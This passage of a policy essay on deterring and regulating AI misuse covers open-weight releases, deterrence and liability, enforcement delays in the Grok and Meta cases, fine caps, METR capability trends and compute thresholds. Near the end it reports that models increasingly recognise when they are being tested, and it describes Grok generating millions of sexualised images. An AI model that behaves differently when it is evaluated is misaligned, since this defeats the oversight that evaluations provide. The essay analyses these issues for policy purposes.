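A provider cannot change or withdraw an open-weight model that a company runs on its own machines. The June shutdown made that advantage much more visible. Lawfare reports that the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate", and that a Japanese laboratory, Sakana, advertised its new model as free of the risk of export controls. Each needless shutdown of a hosted model gives legitimate users another reason to move to open-weight models, which an emergency order cannot shut down.

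Openness also helps defenders. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse the July intrusion, and The Next Web reports that Cisco has released open models that look for vulnerabilities in code. Z.ai argues that such tools should also be available to small security teams and the volunteers who maintain free software, not only to organisations selected by the developer of a closed model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit, because defenders are slower to adapt. The Firefox test supports Papadatos on speed, but maintainers can run the same model on their own code before they publish a fix.

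Researchers need weights for some kinds of safety work, including part of AISI's own. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, also reports a political argument: Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest reason for open models. If only a few companies or governments controlled the most capable systems, everyone else would depend on their goodwill. This is a serious argument for keeping good open models available, but it doesn't require making every new hacking ability public immediately. A delay of six months or a year would preserve most of the benefit.

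Finally, an open model may add little to what attackers can already do. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers working without models like Mythos can find many of the same flaws. This is more reassuring about experts than about people who could not find the flaws themselves. OpenAI tested the question more directly before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, by training the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and at most marginally better at biology than existing open models.

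The comparison with existing open models was good evidence for releasing gpt-oss, but it becomes misleading if every developer relies on it. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release passes the test, however dangerous the models eventually become. Developers should also compare a new model with the open models of a year or two earlier, because hospitals and utilities may still be using the defences they built against those older models.

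## Penalties after the event

A shutdown order cannot stop an attacker who runs a downloaded model, but police can still arrest the attacker afterwards, and courts can hold a careless developer liable. These penalties come too late to stop that attack, but they might prevent another if the people considering it fear punishment enough to give up.

Deterrence theory treats an offence as a gamble. The threat of punishment works if

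chance of being caught × penalty × discount for delay > gain from the offence.

The penalty and the gain have to be in the same unit, such as dollars. The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the delay grows. Suppose a thief expects to gain $1 million and has a 10% chance of being caught. To deter the theft, an immediate fine would have to exceed $10 million. If the fine comes after two years and the interest rate is 10% a year, it would have to exceed $12.1 million.

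### Certainty, severity and speed

In the formula, doubling the chance of being caught has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Durlauf and Nagin hold the product of the two constant and ask which mix of policing and imprisonment a government should choose. But real offenders do not seem to weigh the two equally. In *Deterrence* (2017), a review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin finds far more evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. One explanation is that being caught has bad consequences whatever the sentence, such as other people's disapproval.

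The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), based on an earlier essay by Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment" and says that even very harsh sentences do little if criminals see only a slim chance of capture. Deterrence depends on the chance of capture that offenders perceive, so a developer that quietly catches nearly every plotter deters fewer people than one that is known for catching them. This is a good reason for companies to publish their threat reports.

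The evidence on the speed of punishment is less clear. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2025) ranks it second, behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin considers its effect ambiguous even in theory, because some people would rather get a prison sentence over with. The effect of speed is less ambiguous for fines, because it is always better to pay later. Delay should therefore matter more for companies, which mostly face fines, than for people who face prison.

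### Attackers

Most of this research concerns ordinary crime, and people who would attempt mass murder are unusual. Some expect to die in the attack, so no later penalty can affect them. Others already face the maximum sentence, so a new offence of using AI to kill would add nothing. Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in Tokyo in 1995 even though Japan had the death penalty. Japan executed 13 of the group's members, but not until 2018.

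Courts may be unable to punish attackers who work for a government. The United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020 over NotPetya and other cyberattacks, more than three years after NotPetya spread. It cannot try them while they stay in Russia.

Punishment deters people more when they want to enjoy the proceeds, as ransomware gangs do, or have a career to lose, as laboratory staff do. It can also deter accomplices, whom large plots usually need. Fewer attempts help the defence, though perhaps less than one might hope. In the basic version of the worked example, with a 77% chance of stopping each attempt, deterring ten of the 20 attackers would raise the chance of stopping all the rest from 0.5% to about 7%.

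Even when a company reports its users, few reports lead to an arrest. Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reports that xAI sued a user of its Grok chatbot in July 2026 for making sexualised images of adults and children. Police had already arrested the man in February. According to InternetUA's *xAI вперше подала до суду на користувача Grok* (2026), citing Reuters, xAI told the court that it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material. The reports had contributed to at least 244 arrests, or roughly one for every 300 reports. The true chance of arrest is probably higher, because one person can generate many reports and some investigations are still running. But a would-be offender who saw these figures might well conclude that arrest was unlikely.

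### Companies and the limits of liability

Companies are easier to deter. They have assets, addresses and managers who plan ahead, and their gain from carelessness is mostly money saved on safeguards or earned by releasing a model sooner. A government can influence them by setting safety rules in advance or making them pay for harm afterwards.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability is better if companies know more about the risk than officials do, because the companies can then decide which precautions are worth the cost. It is also usually cheaper to run, since courts get involved only when something has gone wrong. Regulation is better if the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or if the company might never face a lawsuit.

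AI developers know more about their models than most officials do, which favours liability. But a catastrophe could easily bankrupt the company responsible. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses cases where those who might cause harm have assets worth less than the harm. They can lose no more than they own, so they have too little reason to be careful.

Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million and reduces the chance of a $200 billion attack by one in a thousand. It is worth $200 million to society. But if the company has only $20 billion to lose and an even chance of escaping a successful lawsuit, the safeguard saves it

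1/1,000 × ½ × $20 billion = $10 million.

The company would save money by leaving the safeguard out, even though society would gain nearly seven times what it cost.

Developers can escape lawsuits over misuse unusually easily. Victims may never learn which model the attacker used, and if it ran on a private computer, the developer has no record either. Even with a record, the developer can argue that the attacker caused the harm. Courts are only beginning to consider how far a developer is responsible for what its users do. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a case in which the MP Jess Asato wants an order compelling xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, after the chatbot made sexualised images of her.

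*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither liability nor safety regulation is enough alone. Regulators know too little about the risk, and liability deters companies less when they can escape lawsuits or cannot pay. Using both is generally better. For catastrophic misuse, both weaknesses of liability are severe, so the argument for safety regulation is stronger than for most products.

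### Damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks courts could solve much of the payment problem by acting on smaller incidents. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil points out that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Weil would therefore let courts add punitive damages when a smaller incident shows that a company was running such a risk. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* also proposes strict liability, under which victims need not prove negligence. The version Weil presented at Harvard in February 2026 also requires developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous.

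The extra damages for each near miss would be roughly

expected yearly harm the company could not pay for ÷ expected near misses per year.

For example, a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing $500 billion in harm that a company couldn't pay for is an expected $50 million of harm a year. If near misses happen once every two years, each should cost the company an extra $100 million. The company then pays for the catastrophic risk in instalments while it can still afford to.

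If near misses happened only once a century, a company would have to pay $5 billion for each one, and if they were as rare as the catastrophe, the damages would be as impossible to pay as those for the catastrophe. Weil accepts that the scheme would work poorly if companies expected few warning incidents. It is therefore more promising for cyberattacks, where small incidents are common, than for biological weapons. A court would also have to estimate the odds of something that has never happened, and two expert witnesses' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

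Another objection, raised in the discussion of Weil's proposal, is that companies might eliminate the small incidents without reducing the large risk. For example, a developer could block amateurish requests for poison recipes without making misuse any harder for a determined expert. Weil acknowledges this danger. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues in response that damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is correlated with the large risk. That would help if courts could measure the correlation.

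Someone normally has to suffer harm before anyone can sue over misuse. If police arrest a plotter the day before an attack, the case may reveal a great deal about a model's weaknesses, but there are no victims to claim damages. Heavy damages could also make companies more reluctant to disclose near misses, which regulators need to know about.

In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung treat liability mainly as a stopgap until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers expose other people to risks without bearing the cost. But Weil concedes in a post for LawAI that liability cannot sensibly make one laboratory pay for the harm done when its progress pushes rivals to move faster and take less care. Van der Merwe and colleagues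 have the better case on catastrophic misuse, at least where near misses are rare, though liability is worth having until regulation exists.

### How long penalties take

Enforcement lag, the time from a breach to the penalty for it, has lasted years in recent cases against large technology companies. The cases below show how quickly regulators can punish companies with good lawyers, although none was a catastrophe and only the Grok case concerns misuse of an AI model.

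| Case | Breach began | Investigation opened | Interim measure | Sanction | Harm in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, misleading "blue checkmarks" and poor transparency (EU) | August 2023, when the rules began to bind X | 18 December 2023 | None announced | €120 million on 5 December 2025, under appeal | Greater exposure to scams; no reliable total |
| Meta, sending Europeans' data to the United States (Ireland) | July 2020 | August 2020 | Draft order to stop, delayed in court until May 2021 | €1.2 billion in May 2023 | Almost three years of unlawful transfers |
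| Meta, scam advertisements (EU) | Unclear | April 2024 | None announced | None yet; preliminary finding on 3 December 2026 | Users saw scam advertisements billions of times |
| X, sexualised images made with Grok (UK) | Late December 2025 | 12 January 2026 | None announced | None yet | About 3 million images in 11 days |
| The same images (EU) | Late December 2025 | 26 January 2026 | Order to keep documents | None yet | As above |

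The first case led to the first fine under the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) shows that the proceedings took almost two years. Yet the facts were mostly in plain view. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches, one of which involved a checkmark that anyone with an account could see.

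*L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (Boursorama, 2026) reports that the Commission did not accept X's proposals for ending the breaches until 15 July 2026. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is also asking an EU court to annul the fine, and that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case. Companies have less reason to fear a foreign penalty if they expect their own government to contest it.

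The Meta data case took even longer from breach to fine. It began after a July 2020 ruling by the EU's top court struck down the main legal arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. Meta challenged the Irish regulator's draft order, and a judge put the inquiry on hold for months. The final decision gave Meta five months to suspend the transfers, but a new EU–US agreement made them lawful again before the deadline.

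The scam-advertising case is slower still. The European Commission took more than two and a half years to reach the preliminary findings in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), and Meta can now reply before any fine.

### Three million images in 11 days

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 9 January. From this sample, it estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised and about 23,000 showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative count of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, over nine days according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's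 AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

India acted first, sending X a notice on 2 January that demanded removal of the images and a report within 72 hours, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes*. X limited image-making to paying users the following week. Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) reports that Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. By then, Grok had made all 3 million images in the estimate.

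Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, moved quickly by its own standards. It contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). On 14 January X restricted the feature further, but the separate Grok app reportedly still generated undressed images of people. Ofcom could not investigate the app for creating illegal images, because British law covers chatbot images only in certain cases, such as when users can share them with one another.

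Ofcom warned in February that such investigations typically take months. It planned to audit Grok with its own test accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. By 14 October it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the EU case on 26 January, and the case was also undecided in early December. The Commission had ordered X to preserve its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, GDN Online reports.

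A private lawsuit produced a binding order sooner than either investigation. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online abuse, sued xAI and X in Amsterdam. xAI's lawyers said at a hearing on 12 March that strict safeguards had been in place since 20 January, but the judge still had reasonable doubt that they worked, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*. Two weeks later the court banned the companies from making or distributing such images without consent. It set a penalty of €100,000 for each day they failed to comply, as Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026) reports.

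Canada's privacy watchdog concluded in June that Grok had broken privacy law, according to Mullick's *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported the same month that explicit deepfakes were still on the platform.

The threat of punishment probably did some good. Ofcom could fine a company up to 10% of its revenue, according to The Jakarta Post's *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes but regulatory fight far from over* (2026), and X tightened its restrictions two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. But the threat had existed before the images appeared and had not made X prepare. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that X had filed three annual risk reports under the act, none of which assessed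 Grok.

### Fines compared with revenue

The laws written for frontier developers set very different maximum fines. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The EU AI Act allows up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose models. The table applies these limits to a company with $500 million in revenue, SB 53's threshold for a large frontier developer, and to one with $20 billion. OpenAI's finance chief said in January 2026 that its annualized revenue had passed $20 billion.

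| Law | Maximum fine at $500 million in revenue | Maximum fine at $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, per violation | $1 million (0.2%) | $1 million (0.005%) |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million (0.2%) | $1 million (0.005%) |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million (0.6%) | $3 million (0.015%) |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About $17 million (3.4%) | $600 million (3%) |

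A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. A state could charge several violations at once, but it would need 600 to match the European maximum for a company of that size. SB 53's penalties apply to failures such as not publishing a safety framework, not following it or not reporting an incident, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework would owe nothing under the act after an attack.

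Enforcement lag makes small fines weaker still, and interest is the lesser reason. The company goes on profiting from the breach until someone stops it. If leaving out a safeguard saves $1 million a day, the company has an even chance of being caught, and the fine comes after two years, the fine would have to exceed

730 days × $1 million ÷ ½ = $1.46 billion.

In this invented example, even the European maximum for the larger company would be too low. Daily penalties, which the AI Kill Switch Act would introduce, suit a continuing breach better because they grow for as long as it lasts. But a low cap can make them ineffective. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Dutch penalty stops at €10 million, so after 100 days further disobedience would cost nothing extra.

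A regulator also has to collect its fines. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom reported that it had imposed 31 fines, worth more than £7 million, on 11 online services (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Only two of the services had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Most of the others were small and based abroad, and some were deliberately structured to avoid enforcement. Ofcom expects large companies to pay because they usually have assets in Britain that it can seize. Big American AI developers are in the same position, but a small foreign company that offers a model with its safeguards removed might ignore the fine.

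The new AI laws have hardly been tested. The RAISE Act is not yet in force, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI said it had complied. Neither California nor the Commission appears to have announced a fine against a frontier developer under these laws, so developers have little evidence that breaking them would be costly.

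## Changing the rules as AI changes

Fines and lawsuits can only enforce rules that already exist. If a new danger falls outside those rules, as the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside California's, lawmakers have to notice the gap, agree on a rule, pass it and give companies time to comply. This takes months or years, so a new rule can only help against later attacks.

### Too early or too late

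In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma with any new technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Open-weight models are an extreme case, because nobody can recall them once misuse has shown they are dangerous.

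The American law professor Gary Marchant describes a related difficulty, the pacing problem. Technology changes ever faster, but laws are written for the technology of their day, and Marchant argues that legislatures, agencies and courts are getting slower at updating them. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) applies the idea to robots and suggests ways to measure the delay, including how long a change takes to become reliably visible and how long institutions then take to respond with something substantial, such as an enforceable duty. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. By that standard, California had not yet completed its response to the Hugging Face intrusion in early December, more than four months after the companies disclosed it.

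Critics object that both ideas treat technology as something that arrives on its own schedule and leaves the law to catch up, when in fact people set that schedule. For example, Z.ai chose to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. The critics are right that governments and companies together can control the pace, and proposals to slow AI development depend on this. But a single legislature has much less control, since California cannot decide when a Chinese company publishes a model. Collingridge also thought technology could be steered. He recommended developing it in small, flexible steps, so that people could find mistakes while they were still easy to correct.

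### How long the laws took

The table gives the main steps for the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. Most of the European dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

| Date | Law | Step |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | EU AI Act | The Commission proposes the act |
| July 2024 | EU AI Act | The EU publishes the final text |
| September 2024 | SB 1047 | Governor Newsom vetoes California's first bill |
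| February 2025 | EU AI Act | The first bans apply |
| August 2025 | EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models apply, without fines |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | Newsom signs the replacement |
| January 2026 | SB 53 | The act takes effect |
| June 2026 | EU AI Act | Parliament and the Council approve amendments |
| August 2026 | EU AI Act | Most other rules apply, and the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models |
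| December 2026 | EU AI Act | A new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent applies |
| December 2027 | EU AI Act | Rules for most high-risk uses apply, 16 months later than planned |
| August 2028 | EU AI Act | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply, a year later than planned |

The European act took 39 months from proposal to publication, and most of it did not apply until two years after that. In California, SB 53 took effect 15 months after the veto of SB 1047. It was quicker partly because it requires less than SB 1047 would have, and partly because legislators had already spent much of 2024 debating the same questions.

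Amending a law can be faster than writing one. The European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, and the Council gave final approval about seven months later, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, had predicted that the Act would be difficult to amend. The changes mainly postponed duties, which is easier to agree on than imposing them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they only gave Brussels more time.

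The amendments did add one significant restriction. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a ninth prohibited practice, covering "nudification" apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect about 11 months after Grok began undressing people in photographs for users of X. Legislators could add it to an amending bill that was already under way when those images appeared, so 11 months is probably close to the fastest Europe can act.

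### Ten doublings in three years

AI can change a great deal in that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for the research group METR that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs for it, and counts the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Over a given number of months, task length therefore grows by a factor of

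2^(months ÷ 3.6).

| Process | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A three-year law | 36 | 10 | About 1,000-fold |
| SB 53, from the veto to entry into force | 15 | 4.2 | 18-fold |
| A yearly update | 12 | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| The EU's 2026 amendments, from proposal to approval | 7 | 1.9 | 4-fold |
| An agency rule with a six-month deadline | 6 | 1.7 | 3-fold |

These figures apply the current growth rate to processes of each length, but growth used to be slower. In March 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months, which would mean roughly 50-fold growth while the EU was writing its act.

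The length of the tasks a model can complete does not measure how dangerous it is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear goals that a computer can score. Models do worse on messier work. The tests come closest to measuring skills useful in a cyberattack, and provide almost no evidence about whether a model could help a novice grow a pathogen.

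The size of the growth is also disputed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results for 26 models on 228 tasks and finds that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than projected.

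On the other side, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths themselves were less reliable. Naam's objection is more serious, because analyzing the same tests more carefully cannot show how models do on real work. But lawmakers would still have a problem if the true doubling time were twice as long, because task length would grow 32-fold during a three-year law. They need to know whether models will gain a particular dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through sabotaging a power grid, before the law's next update. METR's trend is a reason to expect surprises between updates, but lawmakers cannot use it to predict which ones.

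### How thresholds go stale

Many AI laws use the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for its abilities, because developers can estimate that amount before training begins. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk".

A fixed computing threshold may cover too many models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Officials who supervise 300 models may have little time for the few that could help someone carry out a mass attack.

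The same threshold may also miss important models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically estimated more. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, so it is not low because those stages were left out. SB 53 still covers Anthropic if even one of its models exceeds the threshold, and its most capable models may well do so. But the act requires a transparency report at release only for models above the threshold, and it would not apply at all to a company that kept every model below it.

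Limits based on training compute can become outdated partly because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. CFG cites an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 25 months. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, took 90 to 99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its act. Developers now also rely heavily on later stages and on distillation, which regulators often don't count. Bengio and colleagues add that models can improve their answers by using more computing while they respond, which no training threshold measures.

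*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which defends the method, recommends using the threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing. It also says regulators should update the number and add other measures. That is sensible, but other measures become outdated too. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested basing common limits partly on loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

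Testing for dangerous abilities comes closest to measuring what lawmakers care about, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Tests also become too easy as models improve. By May 2026 METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure models able to complete work that takes people more than 16 hours, and it has since had to add harder tasks.

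### Ways to update rules faster

A legislature can impose a broad duty, such as taking reasonable care to prevent catastrophic misuse, instead of writing a number into the law. The duty covers a new method of attack as soon as someone invents it. New York's original ban on models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm was a rule of this kind. But a company may not learn what the duty requires until a court decides, perhaps years later. Until then, the uncertainty may lead a cautious company to hold back a harmless model and let a reckless one insist that its precautions were reasonable.

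In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) prefers specific obligations written into law. American agencies used to fill in the meaning of vague statutes, but Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to the agencies' interpretations. The EU combines general duties in the AI Act with a detailed code of practice, which is easier to revise than legislation. But according to the European Parliament's timeline, following the code doesn't give developers the legal presumption of compliance that formal standards would.

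Legislatures can also delegate the details to a specialised body. The AI Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. Kornbluh describes a framework from Senator Mark Kelly that would give American technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The US already classifies laboratories that handle pathogens in a similar way.

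Specialists can be slow too. In May 2023, the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk AI. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one that August. The first standard appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request, which is longer than the EU took to write the AI Act. American agencies may lack the money to do better. Kornbluh puts the budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

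Delegation also weakens accountability, because voters cannot remove a standards committee and companies often supply much of its expertise. An American agency might not be independent of politics, since the president can now fire the heads of most independent agencies at will.

Automatic review at least keeps lawmakers from forgetting a threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the act's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes. The Legislature can ignore its recommendations. A sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, puts more pressure on them to act but can remove a useful law by accident. A federal law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed in September 2025, and Congress took about six weeks to restore it.

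A formula can update a threshold without a vote. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a company could not be sure in advance whether its next model would count. A dangerous model might also escape supervision just because a competitor had trained a much larger one.

Default rules put pressure on a slow agency. In 1984 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency a series of deadlines for setting standards on how companies must treat hazardous waste before burying it. If the agency missed the last deadline, in May 1990, companies could no longer bury the remaining wastes. This gave industry a strong reason to want the standards on time, and the agency finished the main set that month. Kornbluh wants Congress to do the same for an AI agency. When Europe's AI standards were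 late, it postponed companies' duties instead, which rewarded anyone who preferred no rules.

A default for AI might forbid the release of models above a certain level of ability until the agency had decided on safeguards. Companies would know exactly when a rule would apply. But legislators would have to write the default years ahead, and it could be badly out of date when it took effect. An agency rushing to avoid the default might also adopt a poor standard.

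Private verifiers could check compliance if the government lacks the staff. Kornbluh reports that California's panel wants state-licensed auditors to oversee the largest developers continuously. Auditors could pay competitive salaries and change a test as soon as they learned of a new jailbreak. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate one model, which gives an idea of a realistic pace, and it skips some models because it has limited capacity.

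An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company it audits chooses and pays it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies paid by the issuers gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The outline of the SAFE AI Act would similarly have the government assign the testers. That would protect their independence, though the public may find it harder to get records from a private firm than from an agency.

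For catastrophic misuse, the best combination is probably a statute that sets a broad duty, an agency that fills in the details, and a strict default that applies if the agency is late. The duty would cover new dangers immediately, and the agency's rules would gradually clarify what companies have to do.

### Do strong rules need a disaster?

Faster procedures are useful only if politicians want to use them. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that international rules have rarely come from foresight alone. The Chernobyl disaster led to nuclear safety norms and transparency requirements, and the 2008 financial crisis led to stricter capital rules for banks, though experts had long understood both risks. If AI follows the same pattern, strong rules will come only after many people have died.

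Lawmakers have sometimes moved earlier. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer. In 1995 governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely. California and New York passed their AI laws without waiting for a catastrophe. But these rules were all fairly easy to follow. Manufacturers had other propellants, armies did not depend on blinding lasers, and SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. The more demanding SB 1047 failed. Politicians can evidently pass modest rules early, but the pattern Chatham House describes may well hold for more demanding ones.

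Smaller incidents can also create pressure for new rules. Nobody died in the Hugging Face intrusion, yet the following month OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53.

Chatham House warns that crises do not reliably produce good rules, and that the result depends heavily on preparation. Preparation helped in the case of American drug law. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, but his bill was struggling until the public learned in 1962 that thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad. Congress passed a much stricter law within months. Lawmakers who expect to act on AI only after a disaster should still draft the rules now.

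### Waiting for evidence

A better argument for delay is that early laws are often wrong. The AI Act's history supports this. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, which were still under way when ChatGPT appeared. If they had passed the original text at once, the law would have largely failed to cover the models most relevant to catastrophic misuse. CFG worries that even the final act came too early and may commit institutions to an approach that does not fit how AI develops. Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems.

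Delaying a law improves it only if lawmakers get useful evidence in the meantime, and for some dangers the first conclusive evidence would be the catastrophe. Lawmakers can learn from small cyberattacks before settling the details of a rule, but for biological attacks they may have to rely on laboratory trials.

The cost of a mistaken rule also depends on how long it lasts. A rule that costs developers $300 million a year would cost them $900 million if legislators took three years to repeal it, but $150 million if an agency withdrew it in six months. Lawmakers can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence if an agency can correct the rule quickly and is as willing to relax it as to tighten it.

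## Acting in advance

Governments cannot write new rules during an attack, but they can respond faster if they decide beforehand what will happen when one begins. They can also make speed matter less by keeping attackers from getting what they need, slowing the arrival of more dangerous models, or making targets harder to damage.

### A plane, a stock market and a bank

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing corrected the software. In December the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a correction the fleet might have about 15 more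 fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

This time regulators acted within days. The next morning, China ordered its airlines to stop flying the plane. The EU's regulator followed on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March, after satellite tracking data showed similarities between the two flights. The FAA had the legal power to ground the plane after either crash, but no rule required it to do so when the estimated risk passed a set level, and it acted only after the second.

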